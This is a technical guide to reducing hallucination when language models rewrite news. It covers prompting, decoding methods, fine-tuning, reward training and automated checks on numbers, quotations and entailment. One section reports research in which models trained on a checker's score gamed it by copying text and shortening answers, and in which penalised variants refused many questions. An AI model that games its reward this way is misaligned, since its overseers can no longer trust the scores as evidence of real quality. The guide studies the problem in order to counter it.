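A program can stop the model from changing quotations by replacing each one, along with its attribution, with a marker such as QUOTE_1 before the rewrite and putting the original text back afterwards. The model can still drop a marker, use it twice or put it after a sentence that gives the quotation a different meaning. The program should check that each marker appears exactly once, and an editor should read the text around it.

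A prompt for the bridge story could combine these ideas:

> Rewrite the story below in about 60 words for a local news website.
>
> First, list every fact in the story, one per line. Give each number with its unit and what it measures. Keep any words that show uncertainty or approximation, and say who made each claim.
>
> Then write the new version using only the facts on your list. Do not add causes, background, descriptions of people or your own calculations. Do not correct the story. If something in it looks wrong or unclear, write a question to the editor after the new version.
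>
> QUOTE_1 stands for a sentence in which chief engineer Ana Reis talks about replacing the bridge. Use QUOTE_1 exactly once, as a separate sentence. Do not use quotation marks, and do not describe what Reis said.
>
> Story: The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close Harbour Street bridge for about 18 months. Engineers said corrosion may have weakened two of its nine supports. Repairs are expected to cost £12.4m, up from a 2024 estimate of £9.8m. QUOTE_1

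Most of these instructions target an error in the fictional rewrite. The ban on causes is meant to prevent errors like the one about steel prices, and the ban on calculations is meant to prevent errors like "a third". The question to the editor lets the model suggest a correction without making it in the story.

The list of facts also helps the editor, who can compare it with the source line by line. But the model can introduce errors when it writes the list. If it drops "may" there, the story will probably lack it too, and comparing the story with the list won't reveal the mistake. The editor should still check the finished story against the original.

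### Amplifying the source's effect on each word

With a prompt, a user can only ask the model to rely on the source, whereas *context-aware decoding* changes the calculation that produces each word. At every step, the software runs the model once with the source and once without it, which shows what the model would write from learned patterns alone. It then favours the words that the source made more likely.

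Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, define the method using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the source − α × logit without the source.

The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and at zero nothing changes. The same rule in terms of probabilities is

adjusted P ∝ P(with) × [P(with) / P(without)]^α,

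where ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a model has written "The bridge will close for about". The source says 18 months, but the model's training data contains many stories about two-year closures. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats "18 months" and "two years" as single tokens and ignores all other options.

| | "18 months" | "two years" |
|---|---|---|
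| Probability with the source | 45% | 55% |
| Probability without the source | 10% | 90% |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Adjusted, α = 1 | 86% | 14% |

With the source in the prompt, the model still gives "two years" a slightly higher probability (0.55) than "18 months" (0.45). But adding the source made "18 months" 4.5 times as likely as before, and "two years" only 0.61 times as likely. At α = 0.5, "18 months" scores 0.45 × √4.5 = 0.95 and "two years" scores 0.55 × √0.61 = 0.43. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these scores become 69% and 31%.

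Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for news summaries and tested eight models, all now very old. LLaMA 30B's score from an automatic checker rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. The largest version of FLAN-T5, already trained to follow instructions, gained less, rising from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN/DailyMail and from 29.8 to 35.0 on XSum. The method helped most when the source conflicted with what a model had learned. On questions about documents with a deliberately swapped name, LLaMA 30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time without the method and 37.7% with it, at α = 1.

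Context-aware decoding is therefore well suited to cases where learned knowledge overrides the source, but it should do little about compression errors. In "Repairs to two weakened supports will cost £12.4m", every detail comes from the source, so the method would make those words more likely too. It is also slower than ordinary decoding. Its two runs should take about twice as long as one, but in a later test with a small Llama model, summaries took about eight to ten times as long.

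### Checking each word before the model writes it

A checker can also reject unfaithful words as the model generates them. But ordinary checkers judge complete sentences, so earlier systems had the model finish the whole summary for every candidate word and then checked the result. This was very slow, and a good word could get a bad score because of an error in the text generated after it.

In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) instead trained a checker to judge unfinished text. An unfinished sentence counts as supported if the source would entail at least one sensible way of completing it. If the source reports a 7–4 vote to close a bridge, "The council voted 7" passes because it could continue "–4 to close the bridge", while "The council voted 8" fails because no ending could make it right.

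The training examples came from GPT-4, which marked the unsupported phrases in existing summaries and wrote new summaries with subtle errors. A summary cut off before its first unsupported phrase counted as supported, and one that included the whole phrase counted as unsupported. The resulting checker has 1 billion parameters, small enough to run at every step.

While the main model writes, the checker estimates the probability p that the source supports the text so far plus each likely next token. If p is below 0.5, the software lowers that token's logit:

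new logit = old logit + λ × log(p / (1 − p)).

The setting λ controls the size of the penalty. Suppose the model gives "8" a 60% chance and "7" a 40% chance, and the checker gives "8" a p of 0.1. With λ = 1, the penalty divides the weight of "8" by nine, and after rescaling "7" has an 86% chance. Tokens with a p above 0.5 keep their original logits, so the checker never raises the logit of a word to which the model gave a low probability.

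The table shows the results on 2,500 XSum articles. A different checker measured the share of sentences that the article supported.

| Llama 3 model | Supported, ordinary | Supported, with the check | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 74.8% | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 3.1 → 5.4 |
| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 5.3 → 7.2 |

Gains on CNN/DailyMail ranged from 2.9 to 7.5 points. With the smallest model, context-aware decoding reached only 70.1% on XSum and took more than twice as long as this method. The 3-billion-parameter model with the check slightly outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model without it, which is useful for a newsroom running a model on its own modest computers.

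The checker still misses many errors. Its F1 score, which is high only if a checker finds most errors and raises few false alarms, was 78 out of 100 on summaries with one planted change but 48 on real model errors. It did worst near the start of a sentence, where it has the least text to judge. English makes this harder because a hedge or an attribution can come last. "Corrosion weakened two supports" is wrong as a complete sentence, but it could still end with "engineers suspect", so a checker that follows the rule has to accept it.

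Harary and colleagues tested only small models writing in English. The method also needs the model's logits, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

### Training on marked errors

Fine-tuning ordinarily uses good examples, but Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also used bad ones in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. To create 111,897 training summaries, they had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarize news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked any words that the source did not support. Usually only a few words in a bad summary are wrong, so marking them means training can discourage only those words.

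The researchers compared three ways to use the marks, where p is the probability that the model gives to a marked token:

- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training and pushes log p down.
- *Unlikelihood training* pushes log(1 − p) up.
- *Task vector negation* trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

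Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training both make a wrong word less likely, but they differ once the word has become rare. If p is the probability the model gives the wrong token, the push on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p in gradient ascent and to p in unlikelihood training. When p has fallen to 1%, gradient ascent still pushes at 99% of full strength, while unlikelihood training has almost stopped. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only when the bad examples had a weight of 1%, and why higher weights could leave a model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still worked at a weight of 70%.

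The gains were modest. Llama 3.1 8B did best with task vector negation, which raised its score on AlignScore, an automatic checker, from 90.0 to 92.4 out of 100 on CNN/DailyMail and from 90.6 to 93.5 on XSum. The baseline was the same model trained only on faithful summaries, so these gains come from the bad examples. But nobody verified GPT-4o's marks, and GPT-4o also supplied one of the main scores, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever GPT-4o marks down.

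### Training on pairs

Preference training can use the same kind of information without locating the error, if the preferred text in each pair is the more faithful one. The hard part is getting pairs that differ mainly in faithfulness.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had each model write two nearly identical summaries of the same text. Two checkers that need little compute scored both summaries. The researchers kept a pair only if the checkers agreed on which summary was better, which removed roughly 27–37% of the pairs. They then trained the models on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

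On XSum, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Much of that gain probably came from undoing what BART had learned from bad reference summaries. Newer models improved less. Llama 3.2 3B went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 82.5 to 83.2. BART reached only 72.0 when the two summaries in a pair were very different.

The trained models were more accurate, but GPT-4o mini rated the trained Llama's summaries better overall than the original's in only 42% of cases, and the trained DeepSeek's in 39%. The trained models had left out details that might have been wrong. For the bridge story, that could mean losing "two of its nine".

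Ye and colleagues also tested models trained on people's general preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. After that training, BART's AlignScore fell from 84.9 to 73.1, and the score of an older model called GPT-J fell from 89.6 to 81.5. This supports the suspicion that people comparing texts often reward something other than accuracy.

He and colleagues made pairs without a checker. They took a list of claims and a text written from it, deleted some claims at random, and had a model write a second text from the shorter list. If the shorter list for the bridge story lacks the 2024 estimate, a text that mentions the estimate is the right answer to the full list and the wrong answer to the shorter one. Because the right answer depends on the list, a model has to use the list and can't learn to prefer one text in general.

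The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on good examples and then trained it on these pairs. On two tasks that allowed omissions but not additions, one of them summarizing BBC articles, the share of supported claims rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. The share of texts with no unsupported claims rose from 36.7% to 52.9%. The second figure matters more to an editor, because even one invented claim requires a correction.

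### Using a checker's score as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a text, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The score can come from a checker, so nobody has to write reference summaries or build pairs. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did this with T5, an older Google model, in a version with 11 billion parameters. Their reward was, in effect,

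(1 − w) × log P(entailed) + w × log(P(original) / P(new)).

P(entailed) is the checker's probability that the article entails the summary. P(original) and P(new) are the probabilities the model assigned to the summary's words before and during training. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original version, since it might otherwise lose its ability to summarize. The weight w was 0.1 in the most faithful version.

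Human raters judged that the article fully supported 56.6% of this version's summaries, compared with 27.3% for ordinary training on XSum. But the checker had accepted 94.7% of this version's summaries, and training can't remove errors that the checker doesn't detect. The researchers examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected and found small additions, such as a name, number or job title, in 28. The checker had accepted most of those, possibly because it relied on knowledge from its own training.

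Training also made the model's summaries less detailed. Of 60 summaries the researchers examined because the checker's verdict had changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported, 27 had lost a detail. In one example, two people arrested on suspicion of manslaughter became simply two people arrested. Less detail isn't always worse, and raters thought that the trained model captured the main point more often (78% of summaries, up from 61.6%). But a court report needs to name the suspected crime. A much smaller version of T5 went further and cut its summaries to half the normal length.

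Developers now use checker rewards with much newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model judge checks whether the supplied text supports every claim in an answer, with an emphasis on very long documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a reward based on whether a judge finds that the context supports an answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". This condition matters for news because a judge that rewarded true statements would encourage the model to correct the source without saying so. Training with this reward on unrelated questions improved results on a test in which the supplied text contradicts common knowledge. Average accuracy on the other questions was slightly lower than with a reward for correct answers alone.

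### How a model can raise its score without becoming more faithful

A reward for supported sentences has an obvious loophole, which is that copied sentences are nearly always supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how much this matters. Let s(c) be the share of copied sentences that the source supports, s(a) the share for sentences in the model's own words, and ρ the share of all sentences that are copied. The reward is then

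R = s(a) + ρ × (s(c) − s(a)).

In one collection of model answers, people labelled 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others as unsupported. At those rates, a model that went from copying 20% of its sentences to copying 80% would raise its reward from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the sentences in its own words would be as unreliable as before.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, to answer questions from supplied passages. They used GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table also shows the results of adding a penalty for copying or a penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one used with T5.

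| | Original model | Checker reward | With drift penalty | With copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences the checker accepts | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Text copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Sentences that add nothing to the question | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Questions the model declines | 6.1% | 0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |

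With the checker reward alone, the answers became short and mostly copied, and they contained the expected facts less often (27.6%, down from 45.5%). Each penalty reduced copying but led to more refusals and more empty sentences. In a news rewrite, an empty sentence would be something like "The council has made a decision about a bridge", which no checker could mark as wrong.

Their solution scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model did not copy it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Training then compares each sentence with the others sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions, the error rate in the models' own sentences typically fell by 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human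 annotators confirmed that errors fell for Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of unsupported sentences dropped from 33.2% to 24.8%.

These were answers to questions, so a newsroom would have to adapt the method. A rewrite has no question to compare sentences with, though the headline might work instead. Direct quotations are a bigger problem, because a reward that gives no credit for copying would push a model toward rewording them. Replacing quotations with markers before training would avoid this. The test for copying also checks only for matching words, so a sentence that swaps a few synonyms can count as original.

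Some developers want models to copy from their sources. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes training models to prefer answers that copy heavily from the supplied text. That makes sense for somebody looking up a regulation, but a newspaper that wanted an agency report reworded would get much of the agency's wording back.

A newsroom that trains a model on a checker's score should therefore also track how long the rewrites are, how much they copy and which details they leave out. It should test the rewrites with a different checker and have people read a sample, because the training score will rise whether or not the rewrites become more faithful.

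## Checking numbers, dates, names and quotations

None of these methods removes every error, so a newsroom still has to check the finished rewrite. Numbers, dates, names and quotations are a good first check, because a program can compare most of them with the source without judging what a whole sentence means.

### The check, step by step

1. Extract every number, date, name and quotation from both texts. Include numbers written as words, such as "two", "a third" and "doubled", and keep qualifiers such as "about" with the number.
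2. Convert each item to a standard form. "£12.4m" and "£12.4 million" both become 12,400,000 pounds, "fell 9%" becomes −9%, and "Tuesday" becomes a calendar date.
3. Record what each number describes. For the bridge story, "2" is not enough. The record should be "supports that may be weak: 2".
4. Look for an item in the source with the same value, unit and description. If there is none, try to calculate the number from others in the source.
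5. Flag whatever has no match and show it to an editor beside the closest sentence in the source.

Skipping the second step causes false alarms. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used a program to look for invented sums of money in summaries of company filings. The program flagged 35% of one model's summaries of real filings that contained sums of money, but the model had copied the amounts correctly and only changed their format.

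The third step is the hardest to automate because it depends on grammar. A language model can do the extraction, but an ordinary program should do the comparison and the arithmetic. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), Ministral 3 8B, a small model, got 72% of financial calculations right. Whenever it got the change between two figures wrong, it had dropped a minus sign, which turns a fall into a rise.

Here is the check applied to the flawed rewrite of the bridge story:

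| In the rewrite | What it describes | In the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Street | the bridge | Harbour Street | match |
| 18 months | length of closure | about 18 months | **flag:** "about" is missing |
| 8–3 | council vote | 7–4 | **flag:** different numbers |
| Tuesday | day of the vote | Tuesday | match |
| two of nine | damaged supports | two of nine | match |
| £12.4m | expected cost of repairs | £12.4m | match |
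| a third | rise since the 2024 estimate | £9.8m to £12.4m, or 26.5% | **flag:** wrong calculation |
| 2024 | year of the earlier estimate | 2024 | match |
| Ana Reis | chief engineer | Ana Reis, chief engineer | match |
| "We may need a full replacement" | words of Ana Reis | "We cannot rule out a full replacement" | **flag:** different words |

The check finds four of the six errors. It misses the change from "may have weakened" to "had weakened" and the invented steel prices, because neither involves a number, name or quotation. These two errors need a check based on meaning.

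A name check should accept different forms of the same name, such as "Reis" for "Ana Reis" or "WHO" for "World Health Organization". But it should flag a first name, job title or party that the source doesn't give, even if it is probably right.

### Five kinds of wrong number

| Error | Example from the bridge story | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | an 8–3 vote | look for the number in the source |
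| Wrong sum | costs up by "a third" | repeat the calculation |
| Wrong unit or scale | £12.4bn, or 18 weeks | compare units as well as digits |
| Misleading rounding | "about £13m" | round the source's number in the same way |
| Attached to the wrong thing | "£12.4m to repair two supports" | compare what the number describes |

*Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to count such errors, used summaries of companies' annual reports. For each number in a summary, a researcher collected every sentence in the report that contained the same number in any format, and looked for one that used it in the same way. If none did, the researcher searched the whole report. The share of wrong numbers was 6.5% for Claude 2.0, 4.0% for Claude 2.1 and 5.7% for GPT-4, though the separate types of error add up to only 4.9% each for Claude 2.0 and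 GPT-4.

In all three models, the most common error was attaching a correct number to the wrong thing, such as turning a profit of $75 million into a debt of $75 million. This result is uncertain because one person labelled summaries of only 20 reports, and the summary given as an example of this error seems to be correct. It said that a kind of revenue made up 89% of the 2018 total, and the report gave the same share for both 2017 and 2018.

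These models are long out of date, but newer ones still make such errors. *NumTrace* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to say how many shares an investment group held in a games company. It answered 256, the holding of one firm in the group, when the whole group held 2,854,645. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on company filings, lists other errors to check for, including millions in place of billions and figures from the wrong quarter or year.

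A proofreader may miss these errors because models' mistakes tend to look reasonable. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 620 wrong answers from two collections of model errors and found only one slip of the kinds typical of human writers, such as a missing digit or wrong unit. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and many of the wrong names belonged to people of the same type, such as another former prime minister of Japan. Writing 8–3 in place of 7–4 fits this pattern. More than half of the 620 answers came from a collection of deliberately produced errors, so the proportions may differ in real rewrites.

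### How close a number has to be

A rewrite may round or combine the source's numbers, so the program can't insist on identical digits. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a Composite Hallucination Index that scores a summary's names, its quantities and its statements about who did what. For quantities, it has four ways of matching:

- *Exact:* the values are the same after conversion, as with "2,500" and "2.5K".
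- *Within 5%:* "approximately 2.5 million" matches 2,487,000.
- *Derived:* the number follows from others by arithmetic. If a company earned $1.2bn in the first quarter and $1.3bn in the second, "$2.5bn in the first half" is a match.
- *Calendar-aware:* "last Tuesday" matches the date it refers to, given the article's date of publication.

The 5% rule is much too loose for news. It accepts 100 deaths in place of 104, and 49% in place of 51%, which turns a majority into a minority. A number needs to pass only one of the four tests, so 1924 would match 2024 if the program treats a year as an ordinary number. The rule can also be too strict. It rejects "about a quarter" for the 26.5% rise in the bridge's repair costs, because 25 is nearly 6% below 26.5.

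For derived matches, the program should also allow only calculations that make sense for the claim, such as adding parts of the same total or calculating the percentage change between two costs. If it can combine any two numbers, it can produce a match for almost any figure. In the bridge story, it could match the false 8–3 vote, because 8 equals the four votes against closure times the two weak supports, and 3 equals 7 − 4.

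Calendar matching is the most useful of the four for news, if the program knows when both texts were published. If the council voted on Tuesday 3 March, "yesterday" is correct in a rewrite published on Wednesday but wrong in one published on Thursday.

A better approach is to set the tolerance by type of number:

| Type | What to allow | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, scores, ages, deaths and injuries | no difference | only 7–4 matches 7–4 |
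| Dates and years | no difference after conversion | "yesterday" for Tuesday, if published on Wednesday |
| Money and large totals | correct rounding to at least two significant figures | £12m for £12.4m, but not £13m or £10m |
| Percentages | the nearest whole number or simple fraction, but never across a threshold such as 50% | "27%" or "about a quarter" for 26.5% |
| Durations and measurements | conversion to another unit, with no added precision | "about a year and a half" for "about 18 months", but not "548 days" |

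A phrase such as "more than 100 deaths" needs a separate test. The source's number must be above 100, but not so far above it that the phrase understates the death toll.

### Why the index's score doesn't suit rewriting

Katwe and colleagues' matching rules are more useful to a newsroom than the score they calculate from them. The score compares three texts: the source, the new summary and a reference summary that a person has already written. For quantities, it is

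(eᵃ + eᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ + eᶠ),

where each letter stands for a value between 0 and 1:

- a measures how many numbers all three texts share.
- b measures how many the new summary shares with the reference.
- c is the share of the new summary's numbers that appear in neither of the other texts.
- d measures how many numbers the new summary shares with the source.
- f is meant to measure how many of the reference's numbers the new summary leaves out.

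Only a and b raise the score. If a summary correctly repeats a number that the reference left out, d goes up and the score goes down. That may make sense when the goal is to choose the same details as a human editor, but not when it is to keep the facts right.

A newsroom also rarely has a reference, because an editor who had already written a good version wouldn't need the model's. Without a reference, a, b and f are all zero. A rewrite that keeps every number correct (c = 0, d = 1) then gets the same score as one whose numbers are all invented (c = 1, d = 0), which is 2 / (2 + 1 + e + 1), or about 0.30.

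The published examples raise another doubt. One gives a summary a quantity score of 0.95, but this formula can't produce a score above 0.64.

Katwe and colleagues tested the full index against human ratings of 1,600 summaries by 16 older systems. They measured how closely its ranking of the systems matched the human ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The index scored 0.66 against the average of four ratings, which included fluency and relevance, but only 0.25 against the rating that matters here, consistency with the source. For individual summaries it scored 0.08. MiniCheck, a program that checks whether the source entails each sentence, scored 0.38 on the same summaries. Most of them had the highest possible consistency rating, which makes the test hard for any method, but an editor deciding whether to publish a particular story shouldn't rely on this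 index.

A program can check a rewrite without a reference text by comparing its claims with data. *Pitwall* (2026) describes a system that writes live briefings about motor races. Before publishing a sentence, the system breaks it into claims of ten types, such as a driver's position or the gap to the leader, and compares them with the race data. The same design should work for other news with predictable kinds of facts, such as election results and company earnings.

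### Using the checks while the model writes

A newsroom can also generate several versions of a story and keep the one whose numbers best match the source. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, did this with a system called HERMAN. They trained it on BBC articles from XSum, labelling the quantities in the original one-sentence summaries as verified. To make incorrect examples, they replaced those quantities with others of the same type from the article. HERMAN then scored candidate summaries written by another model and ranked the highest-scoring one first.

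The evidence that this helped is weak. Three volunteers compared pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 36% of the time. The training labels were also unreliable. About 55% of XSum's summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain one that also appears in the article, so HERMAN must have learned to label many unsupported numbers as verified.

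The idea is still reasonable with a better checker. If 74% of rewrites were free of errors, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one of five had no errors would be 99.9%. This assumes that errors in different rewrites are independent, but a model that gets a sentence wrong once may well get it wrong every time.

#### Numbers in headlines

Headlines are harder because they often contain a number that the article never states. One article reported injuries to nine St. Louis police officers and a state trooper, and its headline was "10 Cops Injured in St. Louis". Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales*, trained Mistral 7B to write such headlines. GPT-4o first wrote notes on thousands of articles, listing the topic, the people and organisations, the numbers, and the steps needed to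 calculate the headline's number. One copy of Mistral learned to write these notes, and another learned to write headlines from the notes and the article.

The trained models produced the right number in 77.2% of headlines, compared with 71.6–74.9% for earlier methods. A number counted as right only if it matched the original headline, so a headline that correctly used a different number from the article was marked wrong. The error rate was 19% when the number could come straight from the article, 61% when it required addition and 75% when it required subtraction. An editor should therefore prefer a number that the article states, and use a program to do any arithmetic.

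Training can also make a model worse with numbers. Li and Liu fine-tuned an older version of Mistral 7B on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. When the source texts contained no sums of money, 97% of the trained model's summaries still included one, compared with under 1% for the original model. The trained model had apparently learned to put certain figures in financial summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of all its summaries, whatever the source was about. After further training on financial questions and arithmetic, the share of summaries with invented sums across all the texts rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. A newsroom that trains a model on its business pages should test it on stories without figures.

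#### Writing down the numbers first

Another approach is to make the model show where each number came from. Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiNarrate*, use this in a system that turns tables of COVID-19 projections into short reports. Before each bullet point, the model has to write a log with four entries: the rows of the table it will use, the values in them, any calculation, and a confirmation that every number in the bullet appears in the log. The software removes the logs before publication but keeps a copy for checking. For the bridge story, an entry might look like this:

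> Source: "Repairs are expected to cost £12.4m, up from a 2024 estimate of £9.8m."
>
> Values: expected cost £12.4m; 2024 estimate £9.8m
>
> Calculation: (12.4 − 9.8) ÷ 9.8 = 26.5%
>
> Check: "up by more than a quarter" agrees with 26.5%

A program can confirm that the quoted sentence is in the source and repeat the calculation.

In one test, a model judge verified all 30 numbers in a report written with the log. Without the log, the report had 46 numbers and the judge verified 70%, or about 32. The log therefore kept out about 14 unverified numbers and hardly changed how many verified ones the report contained. Some of the difference may come from the judging, because the judge could consult the log when there was one. The log may also matter less with a stronger model. Across three reports, GPT-5.5 without the log was about as accurate as EpiNarrate, though it gave only 56 numbers compared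 with EpiNarrate's 90. Nobody seems to have tested the method on news articles, where the model would have to find the values in prose.

### A correct number in a false sentence

Matching can confirm that a number is in the source, but the sentence around it may still be wrong. One of the BBC articles in the HERMAN experiment said a tax on insurance would rise "from 6% to 9.5%". The summary that HERMAN chose said it would increase "by 9.5%", but the rise was 3.5 percentage points. All three volunteers preferred this summary to one that said "by 9%", probably because they could see 9.5 in the article.

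The third step of the check is meant to catch this, provided the record distinguishes a new rate from a change in the rate. The Composite Hallucination Index uses what a number describes only to choose between several possible matches, so if 9.5% appeared once in the source, "by 9.5%" would pass.

Selective use of numbers is harder to catch. In an example from Datta and colleagues, three comparisons of projected deaths showed changes of −6.6%, +0.4% and −8.4%, but the model wrote that deaths fell "by 6.6% to 8.4%". Both numbers are in the data, but the range leaves out the one comparison in which deaths rose. A program could catch this by recalculating the range, but only if it could identify which values to include.

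### Quotations

The checking program should require direct quotations to match the source exactly, ignoring only differences in spacing, line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. *TenetBench* (2026) describes a test in which a model judge had to support 1,343 decisions with passages from the text it was judging. A strict search found 62% of the passages. Another 288 differed only in formatting, so a newsroom's program should accept differences like those. But 133 were shortened or reordered and 85 weren't in the text at all, and an editor should see every quotation of either kind.

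Many current models copy quotations accurately when told to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer medical questions and back each claim with an exact quotation from official guidelines. All of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations matched character for character, as did 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's and 94% of GPT-5.4's, but only 45% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording of the request probably matters. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), the prompt asked for concerns in the parents' own words without saying the quotations had to be exact. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's quotations were exact, although this was a small test in a different language.

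Even an exact match can mislead if the quotation is incomplete. A rewrite that said engineers would "rule out a full replacement" would copy five words exactly from the bridge story but reverse what Ana Reis said. An ellipsis can do the same, as in "We … rule out a full replacement". Zhang and colleagues accept quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, but a newsroom should flag them, along with any quotation shorter than the original sentence, and show the editor the full version.

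The program also has to check that each quotation is attributed to the right person. It should store each quotation in the source with the speaker's name, then compare both with the rewrite. Otherwise a rewrite could attribute Reis's exact words to the council leader and still pass. If the rewrite says only "she said" and the program can't tell who "she" is, an editor should decide.

An exact quotation from the right person doesn't prove that the sentence beside it is true. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98% of its medical claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims. Usually a quotation supported part of a claim but not a detail, such as when to start a treatment. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the guidelines. In a news story, a quotation that only partly supports a claim could hide a mistake. For example, "Reis said the bridge would need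 replacing" is wrong even if her exact words come next.

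## Checking whether the source supports each claim

Matching numbers, names and quotations missed two errors in the bridge story: the claim that corrosion "had weakened" two supports, and the invented rise in steel prices. To find these, a checker has to compare the meaning of the rewrite with that of the source. Better methods have replaced most of the early ones for doing this, but newer checkers still reuse parts of the early methods, and researchers still report scores from them.

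### Why similar wording proves little

ROUGE, long a standard score for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. The usual form of its simplest version, ROUGE-1, is

(2 × shared words) / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

Suppose the reference is the first sentence of the bridge story, which has 15 words.

| Sentence | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
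|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7–3 on Tuesday to close Harbour Street bridge for about 18 months. | 14 | 93% |
| Councillors backed shutting Harbour Street bridge for roughly a year and a half, by seven votes to four. | 5 | 30% |

The false sentence scores three times as high as the true one. Changing 7–4 to 7–3 in the full story alters one of its 51 words, so the score would still be 98%.

BERTScore, which compares embeddings, would give the true sentence a better score, since "shutting" means much the same as "close". But it would hardly penalize the false one, because "7–4" and "7–3" appear in the same kinds of sentence and probably have very similar embeddings.

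Both scores also need a reference summary, which may itself be unfaithful. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) used BBC articles from a collection in which human reviewers found that 37% of the English reference summaries they checked contained information missing from the article. Every summarizer tested was more consistent with the articles than the references were. A summarizer could therefore lose points for leaving out unsupported information that the journalist put in the reference.

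### Comparing sentences by entailment

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts to check summaries with these models did little better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the problem to length. The models were trained on pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a model gave a 91% probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. When the model compared that sentence with each sentence of the article separately, the highest probability of entailment was 4%.

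Their method compares every sentence of the source with every sentence of the rewrite. For each sentence of the rewrite it keeps only the best match, and then it averages:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j),

where E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails rewrite sentence j, and N is the number of sentences in the rewrite. It could check about 435 articles a minute on one graphics card.

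The method's main weakness is that it gives low scores to faithful sentences that combine facts from different parts of the source. For example, "A bridge that may have two weakened supports is to close for about 18 months" is faithful to the bridge story, but the story's first sentence covers only the closure and its second covers only the supports, so neither entails the whole sentence. Checking against two source sentences at a time improved the results by less than one percentage point.

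### Asking both texts the same questions

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed a different test: if a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the source. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, refined this into four steps:

1. Pick out the noun phrases in the rewrite, such as "higher steel prices".
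2. Write a question that each phrase answers, such as "Why are repairs expected to cost more than the 2024 estimate?"
3. Answer the question from the source alone.
4. Score how closely the two answers match, giving zero if the source has no answer.

The bridge story gives no reason for the rise in cost, so "higher steel prices" should get zero. The final score is the average over all the questions.

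Asking about every noun phrase matters. When Fabbri and colleagues asked only about names and similar items, balanced accuracy fell from 77.5% to 66.4%, because an average summary contained only three of them. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of faithful texts that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing scores 50%.)

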